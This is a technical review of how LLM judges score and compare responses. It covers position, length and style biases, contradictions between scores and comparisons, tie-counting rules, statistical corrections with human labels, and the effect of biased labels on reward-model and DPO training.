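Developers often include a few worked examples in a judge's prompt, and the labels on those examples can shift the verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B four examples and asked it to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the examples.

When one or two of the four examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate on both datasets. With three acceptances, it accepted 86% of answers on one dataset, where people accepted 56.5%, and 83% on the other, where people accepted 63.5%. On the first dataset, it wrongly accepted 66 of 200 answers and wrongly rejected 7. This evidence comes from only one small judge and one set of mostly accepted examples, which also had a different mix of questions.

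Raising every response's chance of acceptance produces more ties without favoring any one response. If four responses each have an independent 86% chance of acceptance, the judge accepts all four 55% of the time, compared with 10% at the human rate. The experiment didn't include comparisons, but a developer who shows a judge example comparisons has the same reason to balance how often each slot wins.

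### Whether comparison amplifies surface features

Position bias can't arise when a judge sees one response at a time. Length, tone and style can affect both individual ratings and comparisons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether they affect comparisons more, using four Llama and Qwen judges. They recorded which response in each MT-Bench pair a judge preferred. Then they told a model to rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more agreeable, while leaving the facts and any mistakes unchanged.

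The rewritten response became the winner in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect. The comparisons combined results from both orders of the responses, so position bias doesn't explain the difference.

In a second test, the responses followed the same formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. When judges scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score on 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, but when they compared the responses directly, they chose the tie option on only 2% to 7%.

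Rounding may make scores look more stable than they are. Tripathi and colleagues computed probability-weighted scores from 1 to 7, which almost never tie exactly, so they presumably rounded the scores before counting ties. If an assertive tone raises a response's expected score from 5.8 to 6.1, both values round to 6 and the judge appears unaffected. Training on the unrounded scores would still reward the tone, and GRPO's rescaling could enlarge the reward. Lukassen and colleagues found similar hidden shifts in decision models. Under several kinds of irrelevant change, the median model's verdict stayed the same but its probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts.

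Rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tripathi and colleagues also paired a response that followed every instruction with one that broke some of them, then made only the worse one more assertive. The comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse response had broken only one or two of its three instructions. The scores remained about as accurate as before, so they still reflected real differences in quality.

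An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), found that comparing responses has both a drawback and a benefit. It used ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and adversarial pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse response looks better on the surface. The table shows how often each method matched the human label.

| Judge | Adversarial pairs, scores | Adversarial pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
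|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Scores did better than comparisons on the adversarial pairs but worse on the ordinary ones. Ties may explain some of the scores' weaker results on ordinary pairs, because the team used the judge's printed scores on MT-Bench, which tie more often than the probability-weighted scores it used on LLMBar. On adversarial pairs, comparisons trailed scores by 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 with GPT-4o, so the gap may be small for current judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested only comparisons, so their results can't show whether scores would have done better.

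An AI judge can notice a response's flaws and still wrongly choose it. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the chosen response. In those cases, the judge evidently gave too much weight to something else.

### What training learns from each error

Suppose two responses are equally good and one is longer. A judge that always picks the first slot will pick the longer response half the time if the order is random. Over many such pairs, Bradley-Terry training gives length no reward. If the judge instead picks the longer response 68.7% of the time, as in the *PRIMEAPE* ties, the longer response gets a reward advantage of

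log(0.687 / 0.313) ≈ 0.79

Under RLHF's penalized objective, that advantage multiplies the best policy's odds of writing the longer response by 2.2 if β is 1, and by about 2,600 if β is 0.1. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but a moderate bias in the labels can still produce a strong bias in the policy.

Random errors still change the reward gap between two responses, and the developer needs more labels to estimate it. If a judge picks the better response on 80% of pairs and whichever response comes first on the rest, the better response wins 90% of the time when the order is random. It still ranks higher, with an implied reward gap of about 2.2.

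Position bias is random only if the order of the responses is unrelated to their content. This is usually true, because responses that a policy samples for the same prompt come in no meaningful order. It fails if a program always puts the newest policy's response in slot A and an older policy's response in slot B, because a judge that favors one slot then favors one of the policies.

### Swapping the order and discarding flipped verdicts

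Choosing the order at random for each pair turns position bias from a systematic error into noise, with no extra calls to the judge. Running both orders and averaging the results removes the bias from each label, because b cancels and leaves q, but it doubles the number of calls. He and colleagues averaged agreement over both orders when they tested AI preference labels.

Averaging usually improves accuracy. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found that averaging raised 50 open-weight judges' mean agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5% across eight benchmarks, but lowered it from 48.3% to 45.6% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. The judges prefer longer answers, which are usually the wrong ones in that dataset. Random-looking position errors had partly hidden this bias, and averaging removed those errors.

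A developer can also have the judge compare each pair in both orders and discard the pairs on which its verdict changes. With some judges, this loses a lot of data. In *PRIMEAPE*, verdicts were consistent across the two orders only 70% of the time for overall quality and 62% for relevance. The remaining labels can also be wrong. A judge that strongly favors longer responses will pick the longer one in both orders, so the filter keeps those labels and removes many of the close calls.

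Recording a changed verdict as a tie keeps the pair but pulls the win rate toward 50%. If a model would win 70% of its comparisons and the judge contradicts itself on 40% of them, the measured win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. Gondara and colleagues used this rule to evaluate their trained models, so they only compared win rates from the same judge.

### Changing how the judge decides

Telling a judge to ignore a feature often has little effect. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction against length bias, each of their four judges kept at least 97% of its verdicts. Having the judge analyze each response separately before comparing them can help more. PREPAIR, a method from Jeong and colleagues, does this and gives the judge both analyses for the comparison. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 49% to 71%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 86%. The method needs one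 additional call per response, although developers can reuse each analysis in several comparisons.

Developers can also train the judge itself. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages, the second of which favors judgments that don't depend on order, length or formatting. Agreement with people on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the second stage, agreement still reached 75.7%, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training. Zhou and colleagues added irrelevant but attractive features to rejected responses and trained the judge to keep rejecting them. This reduced bias and largely preserved general accuracy. This kind of training needs new data for each bias, and developers can include only the biases they already know about.

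Mukherjee and Sitaram left the judges unchanged and read their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. They used human labels to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the better response from those activations. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the probe agreed with human labels 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judges' verdicts when averaged over both orders of the two responses.

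Much of that improvement came from response length. Choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this dataset, so a probe can do well by learning that rule. After the analysts removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy was 68.6%, against about 51% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore held some information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect. On benchmarks where length barely predicted the human label, the probe was barely more accurate than averaging the judge's verdicts over both response orders.

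The same work tested how biased labels affect a policy trained on them. A small model trained with DPO on one judge's verdicts for the adversarial pairs preferred the correct response on only 46% of 80 test pairs. The figure rose to 79% with the probe's labels and 83% with human labels. The test pairs came from the same dataset, so this policy could also have improved its score by learning to prefer short answers. On a less misleading dataset, the probe's labels improved the result by only a point or two. The method also requires access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

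Researchers can also locate biases inside a judge. Switching off a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing the internal direction that represents length eliminated the preference for longer responses but left agreement with human labels unchanged, so removing a bias doesn't necessarily make a judge better at recognizing quality.

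### Correcting AI labels with human labels

A developer with a small set of human labels can use them to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Adding the human labels to a large AI-labeled dataset barely reduces that bias. If a judge picks the longer response in 70% of 9,500 pairs, and people pick it in 55% of 500 similar pairs, the longer response wins in about 69% of the combined pairs.

The alternative is to have the judge label the 500 human-labeled pairs as well. If it picks the longer response in 70% of those, its bias is about 15 points, and subtracting this from the large dataset's 70% gives 55%. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the DPO loss:

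corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labeled pairs − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on the human-labeled pairs

The second average estimates how much the judge's mistakes distort the first. The weight w matters when the two datasets contain different kinds of response. It is the probability that the model behind the AI-labeled data would write the pair, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labeled data would write it. These probabilities can differ enormously for long responses, so a few pairs with very large weights can dominate the correction.

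Xia and colleagues also developed a version that estimates human preference probabilities directly, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. In experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, both methods did better than training on a mix of the two kinds of label, and came close to training on human labels for the whole dataset.

The correction removes systematic error, but how much precision the AI labels add depends on how often the judge agrees with people. In the example above, suppose the judge and people disagree on 25% of pairs, with only the judge picking the longer response on 20% and only the people picking it on 5%. The corrected estimate of 55% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, almost the same as using the 500 human labels alone. If they disagree on only 15% of pairs, always in the same direction, the standard error falls to 1.7 points. A judge with a consistent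 bias is therefore easier to correct than one whose errors go both ways, even when the average bias is the same.

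## When scores and comparisons contradict one another

A developer needs human labels to show that a judge is wrong, but can show that it is inconsistent by asking it about the same responses in different ways. In a score-comparison conflict, the judge gives response A a higher score than response B when it scores each alone, but prefers B when it compares the two. Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. If it prefers C to A, its verdicts form a cycle. A judge also violates transitivity if it calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C.

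One set of scores can never form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. This doesn't make scores more trustworthy, since a judge that drew its scores at random would never produce a cycle either.

### Ratings and rankings that disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) made the best-known early measurement in *Peering Through Preferences*. They had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and also compared pairs in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, they recorded the pair as "equal". Human workers rated and compared the responses in 500 of the pairs.

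The team then converted the ratings into preferences, counting equal ratings as a tie, and checked whether they matched the direct comparisons. A pair counted as consistent only if both methods gave the same result: the first response, the second, or a tie. The two methods disagreed on 58% of pairs when GPT-3.5 gave the feedback and 59% when people did. The breakdown shows how much of this disagreement came from ties.

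| Result for a pair | GPT-3.5 Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Ratings tied, comparison chose a winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Ratings chose a winner, comparison tied | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Most of the roughly 60% disagreement between scores and comparisons came from pairs on which only one method gave a tie, and outright reversals were fairly rare. Still, agreement was weak. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed on 38% of those pairs for GPT-3.5 and 34% for people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all pairs, GPT-3.5's two sets of labels matched 42% of the time, only slightly more than the 38% expected from unrelated labels with the same proportions of ties and wins.

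Separate groups of workers gave the ratings and the comparisons, so part of the disagreement in the human figure is between people. In a small additional test, GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50% of pairs, slightly better than GPT-3.5.

Bansal and colleagues offer two explanations for these contradictions. The inconsistent pairs had closer ratings than the consistent ones, so small changes in judgment could alter the result. People also seemed to weigh different qualities when comparing responses than when rating them. In one example, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those rating each response separately marked the first down for being dense and not following the instructions.

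A further test suggests that seeing both responses matters more than whether annotators give scores or choose between them. When annotators saw both responses and rated each from 1 to 7, the preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, since a second round of separate ratings wouldn't exactly match the first.

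The choice of method also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each new instruction. People compared the selected responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Responses picked by the comparison-trained reward model won 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for those picked by the rating-trained model and 33.9% for those chosen at random.

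When people instead rated each response separately, selecting responses with the rating-trained model raised the win rate by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model. That 0.7-point difference is too small to show a reversal, but the comparison-trained model no longer had its six-point lead. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator. A developer who evaluates policies with the same kind of label used in training may therefore unintentionally favor that kind of label.

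### Counting and reducing contradictions with TrustJudge

*TrustJudge* measured both kinds of contradiction on questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, with answers from strong and weak models. Like Bansal and colleagues, it counted a tie in one label and a winner in the other as a conflict between scores and comparisons. With scores from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its comparisons on 23.32% of 10,800 pairs, and GPT-4o's did on 27.95%. These rates are about half those in the earlier work, perhaps because the judges were better and the dataset contained equal numbers of responses at every score level.

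Replacing the judge's printed score with an expected score on a 100-point scale lowered the conflict rate to 14.89% for Llama and 22.60% for GPT-4o. For Llama, expected scores on the original five-point scale lowered the rate to 17.08%, so most of the improvement came from using the judge's probabilities rather than from widening the scale.

For comparisons, the baseline method ran each pair in both orders and recorded a changed verdict as a tie. TrustJudge adds up the probabilities from the two orders instead:

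total for A = P(A wins, with A shown first) + P(A wins, with B shown first)

TrustJudge adds up each outcome's probabilities from the two orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A a 60% chance, B 35% and a tie 5% when A comes first. When B comes first, it gives A 45%, B 50% and a tie 5%. The baseline counts one win for each response and records a tie. The totals are 1.05 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.10 for a tie, so TrustJudge records a win for A. Lee and colleagues averaged over both orders in the same way to make soft labels, but TrustJudge turns the result into a single verdict.

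This lowered Llama-3.1-70B's transitivity violation rate, the share of sets of five responses with at least one violation, from 15.22% to 4.40%. Each set contains ten groups of three, so if violations were independent, these rates would correspond to about 1.6% and 0.5% of groups of three. For sets of four, the rate fell from 7.23% to 1.94%. Smaller judges were much less consistent, with Llama-3.2-3B's rate on sets of five falling from 54.69% to 17.76%.

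Most of the violations involved ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that puts the share at 85% to 90%. Even the category that *TrustJudge* calls circular includes cases where the judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C equal. The baseline turned every changed verdict into a tie, which created many of the ties that later broke transitivity. Adding the probabilities removed those ties.

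The gain in accuracy was much smaller. Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts matched the human-verified labels 81.6% of the time with TrustJudge and 80.4% without it.

### What a single reward does with a cycle

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model has to give each response one number, and no three numbers can satisfy all three verdicts. The gaps between them always cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

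All three verdicts require positive gaps, and positive numbers can't add up to zero.

When three verdicts form a cycle, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. Each verdict then has a loss of 0.69, for a total of 2.08. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 would match the first two verdicts at a loss of 0.31 each, but the third would have a loss of 2.13, for a total of 2.75. The loss grows faster for a reward gap in the wrong direction than it shrinks for one in the right direction, so matching two of the three verdicts doesn't lower the total.

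DPO starts at this solution because the policy is initially identical to the starting model, so all the implied rewards are zero. If the three pairs are in the same batch, they push each response's probability up once and down once with equal strength, and the pushes cancel. If all three responses also beat a fourth, D, the policy still learns to avoid D.

When the win rates in a cycle are unequal, the fitted rewards can reverse a verdict. Suppose A beats B in 90% of comparisons, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%. The best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are about 0.42, 0 and −0.42. They predict that A beats C 70% of the time, although C won most of their comparisons. They also predict that A beats B, and B beats C, only 60% of the time instead of 90%. A developer could instead use the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that overturns the fewest verdicts. In an evenly balanced cycle,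 however, three rankings tie.

Inconsistent ties are much less of a problem for a single reward. Suppose a judge calls two responses equal whenever they differ by less than one point, and three responses are worth 8.0, 7.4 and 6.8. It will call the top two equal and the bottom two equal, but prefer the first to the last. These verdicts are intransitive, but they all follow from the three scores and the one-point threshold. A Bradley-Terry fit that counts each tie as half a win gives rewards of about 0.76, 0 and −0.76, which puts the responses in the right order.

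A reward model's training data may not contain the contradiction. If the dataset includes only the comparisons of A with B and of B with C, the fitted model will rank A above C, and nothing in the data will show that the judge would have preferred C to A. Sun and colleagues noted that most responses appear in only one comparison, so most cycles go undetected.

### Measurements on newer judges

Newer judges still contradict themselves, especially on responses of similar quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of differing ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. This setup is closer to training, where one policy writes every response to a prompt. The table shows how often a judge's comparisons matched the preferences implied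 by its scores, and how often its verdict changed with the order of the responses.

| Judge | Comparisons match scores, easy set | Comparisons match scores, hard set | Verdict changes with order, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.9% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5% | 40.3% | 57.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the steadiest of the four when the order changed, but on the hard set its comparisons matched its scores least often. Llama-3.1-8B was the least steady, yet its comparisons matched its scores almost as often as GPT-5-Chat's did. A developer therefore cannot use one kind of consistency to estimate the other. Ties probably explain much of the drop on the hard set, since six answers from one capable model will often get the same score.

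Feng and colleagues also counted how many verdicts would have to change for a judge's comparisons to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Each question had 15 pairs, each judged in two orders, for 30 verdicts. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 4.1 changes and GPT-5-Chat needed 6.7. When the verdict on a pair depends on the order, at least one of the pair's two verdicts must change. Such pairs account for at least 3.8 of Gemini's changes and 6.5 of GPT-5-Chat's, so cycles need not explain much of the measured incoherence.

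Results from 2026 support this. Brocai and Becker tested six judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. No judge produced a complete cycle on either dataset. Violations in which a judge tied two of the three pairs but had a preference in the third were common, at 9.5% and 13.8% of groups of three for GPT-5.4-mini and up to 29.3% for the small Gemma-3-4B. As in TrustJudge's baseline, they counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the texts.

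Brocai and Becker argue that such violations can be valid, for the same reason as in the example of 8.0, 7.4 and 6.8, and that they do little damage to a ranking. On the readability texts, Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on 78% of pairs when the order changed, and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%. The two models' final rankings still correlated about equally well with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on pairs that people had placed far apart best predicted a good ranking (correlation 0.90). The rate of transitivity violations had a correlation of −0.61, which was not statistically significant with so few data points.

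Judges' inconsistency on close pairs is less of a problem for someone ranking 200 texts that differ widely in quality. It is more serious in training, where a policy's responses to one prompt are often close in quality, so nearly every pair is the kind that judges compare inconsistently.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes AI judges more consistent. Wang and colleagues found that comparisons became more accurate but less transitive when the judge reasoned before its verdict. In *TrustJudge*, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate a reasoning model had a conflict rate of 58.75%, compared with 29.73% for the ordinary version. But Feng and colleagues found that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as they raised its reasoning effort.

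### Whether a contradiction is an error

A contradiction may be only noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges often chose a winner. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can make a trivial difference look like a real one. However, the pairs were deliberately close, and the study had no independent measure of which response was better, so the judges may sometimes have found a real difference that the scores did not reflect.

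Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, did have a reference score for each response. GPT-5 scored the responses in 7,000 pairs from 0 to 100 and also compared them directly. Its scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, but its comparisons tied on only 3.9%. On 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference favored one response. The comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time, so when the scores tie and the comparison doesn't, the comparison often reflects a real difference in quality. Its accuracy on these pairs ranged from 66.3% when the reference gap was small to 94.1% when it was large, so Yagubyan's warning still applies to close pairs.

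Comparisons may reveal flaws that separate scores miss. Suppose two answers recommend the same medicine, but only one mentions a dangerous interaction with another drug. A judge that sees only the other answer may not notice the omission and may give it an 8. The omission is obvious when the judge sees both answers. But a comparison can also make an irrelevant feature stand out, as it did when Tripathi and colleagues made the losing response sound more assertive. A contradiction between the scores and the comparison therefore shows that seeing the second response affected the judgment, but not whether the judgment improved.

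Cycles can also come from a reasonable way of comparing. In the next example, a judge scores three responses on three qualities.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 5 | 21 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 |

If the judge prefers whichever response is better on more qualities, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two qualities to one. The cycle appears even though the judge's criteria never change, because counting wins ignores how large each difference is. Adding up the scores instead gives a three-way tie.

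Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences broke transitivity on 8.5% of prompts when it compared answers from three models of similar quality, and on 4.0% when the models clearly differed. Position bias explained some of these violations, but others remained on prompts where swapping the order of the answers changed none of the verdicts. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to criteria that work like rock-paper-scissors. When averaged over all the prompts, the preferences among 20 models contained no cycles.

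Feng and colleagues propose instead that the judge's criteria change from one pair to the next, which they call situational preference. They had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. On the hard set, this reduced verdict changes between the two orders by 16.1% and the number of corrections needed for a consistent ranking by 11.0%. This is only weak evidence for their explanation, since most of the inconsistency remained. Also, reversing the order leaves the same two responses in the prompt, so criteria that depend on the pair wouldn't explain why the verdict changes.

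Asking about one quality at a time doesn't remove the contradictions either. When *TrustJudge* had Llama-3.1-70B judge factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, the model's ordinary scores and comparisons conflicted on an average of 52.2% of pairs. That is more than twice the rate for overall quality, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because the tests used different responses.

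## Which kind of label agrees better with human judgments

A judge's scores and comparisons sometimes favor different responses. The usual way to test which kind of label is right more often is to measure how often each agrees with human labels. For scores, the higher-scoring response counts as the judge's choice.

He and colleagues ran this test on ten judges, and the result is their main evidence that scores are the better form of supervision. The judges were GPT-4 and nine open-weight models with 7 to 405 billion parameters. The pairs came from three public datasets of Reddit post summaries, helpful replies and harmless replies, with 1,000 pairs from each. Every judge scored each response from 1 to 10 and compared each pair in both orders, with greedy decoding and no worked examples. The table gives agreement with the human labels for six of the judges, and its comparison figures are averages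 over the two orders.

| Judge | Summaries, scores | Summaries, comparison | Helpfulness, scores | Helpfulness, comparison | Harmlessness, scores | Harmlessness, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.12% | 72.91% | 73.81% | 73.67% | 79.08% | 55.64% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.32% | 72.76% | 74.34% | 68.14% | 81.58% | 60.25% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.70% | 58.13% | 73.07% | 69.82% | – | – |
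| Qwen2-72B | 74.97% | 71.35% | 73.25% | 71.15% | 73.89% | 67.19% |
| Mistral-8x7B | 75.86% | 67.76% | 72.35% | 68.59% | 72.13% | 51.22% |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.32% | 65.74% | 72.10% | 66.42% | 61.86% | 61.40% |

Scores agreed better with human judgments than preference labels did in all 28 combinations of judge and dataset that had results. Their average lead was 5.8 points on summaries, 3.5 on helpfulness and 11.3 on harmlessness. The two Llama-3 judges have no harmlessness results because the material triggered their safety training and they returned too many invalid answers.

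A percentage based on 1,000 pairs has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. If the errors in the two figures were independent, a gap would have to reach about 4 points to be clearly more than chance, and 17 of the 28 gaps do. The gaps of 0.14 points for GPT-4 on helpfulness and 0.46 points for Qwen2-7B on harmlessness are negligible. Still, all 28 gaps are in the same direction, which is very unlikely to be luck. But all ten judges saw the same pairs and prompts, so a flaw in either would push every judge in the same direction.

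He and colleagues also report that using a larger judge usually improves scoring more than comparing. They tested four model families at two sizes each and found this pattern in 8 of the 11 combinations of family and dataset. On helpfulness, though, the larger Qwen2 judge gained about 1 point over the smaller one at scoring and about 5 at comparing.

### A contradictory prompt for harmlessness

The largest gaps are on harmlessness, and the wording of the comparison prompt may explain them. In the scoring prompt, the judge rates a response from 1 (completely harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful), and the last line is "SCORE:". In the comparison prompt, the judge has to choose the more harmful response, but the last line is "Preferred Response=", so a judge that follows the last line instead of the instruction names the less harmful response.

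Suppose GPT-4 can recognize the less harmful response 79% of the time in either format, but follows the last line of the comparison prompt on 40% of pairs. On those pairs, its answer has the opposite meaning, and its agreement becomes

0.6 × 79% + 0.4 × 21% ≈ 56%

This matches the published figure. For Llama-3.1-405B, a misreading on 34% of pairs would be enough.

The pattern across judges supports this explanation. Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4 scored harm better than any other judge, yet they were among the three worst at comparing it. The far smaller Mistral-7B reached 63.5% on the comparisons. If comparing harm were harder than scoring it, the small judges would be the most likely to fail. The evidence is indirect, and rerunning the experiment with a corrected last line would settle the question. Without harmlessness, scores lead by an average of 4.7 points instead of 6.6.

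### Agreement in each order

He and colleagues also reported results separately for each response order, using eight open-weight judges. Agreement averaged 63.03% when the response that people preferred came first and 69.30% when it came second, so on average the judges favored whichever response came second. The team attributes this to the length of the comparison prompt, but that can't explain why Qwen2-7B favored the first response.

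The six-point difference understates the bias because it averages effects in opposite directions. Moving the preferred response from first to second place raised agreement from 57% to 76% on summaries and from 66% to 70% on helpfulness, but lowered it from 68% to 59% on harmlessness. A tendency among the judges to answer "2" whatever the question would explain the reversal, because on harmlessness "2" means that the second response is more harmful, which is correct when the preferred response comes first.

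The most extreme case is Llama-3.1-70B on summaries. It agreed with people on 27.53% of pairs when the preferred summary came first and on 93.80% when it came second. Taken alone, the first figure suggests a judge much worse than a coin toss, and the second suggests an excellent one. If both runs covered the same pairs, the two figures limit how often the judge gave the same verdict in both orders:

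right in both orders: at least 27.53 + 93.80 − 100 = 21.33%, and at most 27.53%

wrong in both orders: at most 100 − 93.80 = 6.20%

The judge therefore gave the same verdict in both orders on between 21% and 34% of pairs. At least 27.53 / 33.73 ≈ 82% of those consistent verdicts were right. On the other pairs, at least 66% of the total, the verdict depended on the order. The judge could evidently tell a good summary from a bad one in some cases, but its bias toward the second slot kept it from doing so in most of the others.

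The two accuracies average 60.7%, which is the judge's expected accuracy when the order is random. Keeping the verdicts that are the same in both orders and choosing at random for the rest would give the same expected accuracy, because a verdict that changes with the order is right in exactly one of the two orders. But the average doesn't measure the accuracy a developer would get by discarding the verdicts that changed, or by adding up the judge's probabilities across both orders as in *TrustJudge*.

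### Four ways to count a tie

In this experiment, the comparison loses half a point when its verdict changes. The equivalent problem for scores is a tie. Developers can count a tie as wrong, right or half right, or drop the pair, but they often don't state which rule they use. He and colleagues say that the response with the higher score wins, but give no rule for equal scores.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* shows how much the rule matters. It covers twelve judges and 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The reference labels are GPT-4's preferences, so the results say little about agreement with people, but the arithmetic of ties is the same. The published figures are strict agreement, which counts a tie as wrong, and lenient agreement, which counts it as right. The difference between them is the share of ties, and the other two measures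 follow:

agreement with ties as half = strict agreement + ties / 2

agreement with ties dropped = strict agreement / (1 − ties)

| Judge and scale | Ties | Tie counts as wrong | Tie counts as right | Tie counts as half | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, 1 to 5 | 42.5% | 50.1% | 92.6% | 71.4% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-70B, 1 to 10 | 27.1% | 61.2% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 84.0% |
| InternLM2.5-20B, 1 to 5 | 69.0% | 16.9% | 85.9% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
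| InternLM2.5-20B, 1 to 10 | 33.8% | 34.3% | 68.1% | 51.2% | 51.8% |

For one set of scores from Llama-3-70B, agreement is 50% if ties count as wrong, 71% if they count as half right, 87% if they are dropped and 93% if they count as right. The way ties are counted can also change which scale looks better. The 1–5 scale has higher agreement when ties are dropped or counted as right, and the 1–10 scale does when they are counted as wrong or half right. InternLM2.5-20B has 86% agreement on the 1–5 scale when ties count as right, but a developer who used its scores to pick a response would do barely better than chance.

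The wider scale raised strict agreement and lowered lenient agreement for all twelve judges. When ties count as half, the change in agreement ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 3.4. Most of the scale's apparent effect therefore came from how many ties the judges gave, and their ability to pick the better response hardly changed.

A developer who has to choose one response from every pair should count each tie as half correct, since a random choice is right half the time on average. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* warns that this rule makes judges look better than they are. A judge that ties on 50% of pairs, gets 40% right and gets 10% wrong has an accuracy of 65%. But a developer who breaks ties at random would actually get 65%. The figure misleads only someone who wants to know how often the judge is right when it doesn't tie, which is 80% of the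 time.

The missing rule matters a great deal for the ten-judge experiment. If He and colleagues dropped ties, they tested scores only on the pairs that the judge could separate, but tested comparisons on the hard pairs too. On summaries, the ten judges averaged 72.8% with scores and 67.0% with comparisons. If they tied on 25% of pairs, counting those ties as half would bring the score figure down to

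0.75 × 72.8% + 0.25 × 50% ≈ 67.1%

and the lead would disappear. On helpfulness, a tie rate of 16% would be enough. On the 1–10 scale, the twelve judges in the latent-ratings work tied on 23% to 48% of pairs, so neither rate is far-fetched. Only the harmlessness lead would need an unusually high rate, 49%, and there the prompt is a more likely cause.

The published gaps need no adjustment if ties already count as half, but they understate the advantage of scores if ties count as wrong. The decimals are weak evidence of how ties were handled. A figure such as 74.97% can't come from 1,000 pairs, even with half points for ties, so the team must have left some pairs out. However, the comparison figures for single orders, such as 58.42%, can't come from 1,000 pairs either, and the comparison prompt allowed no ties. Unreadable answers may therefore account for all the missing pairs.

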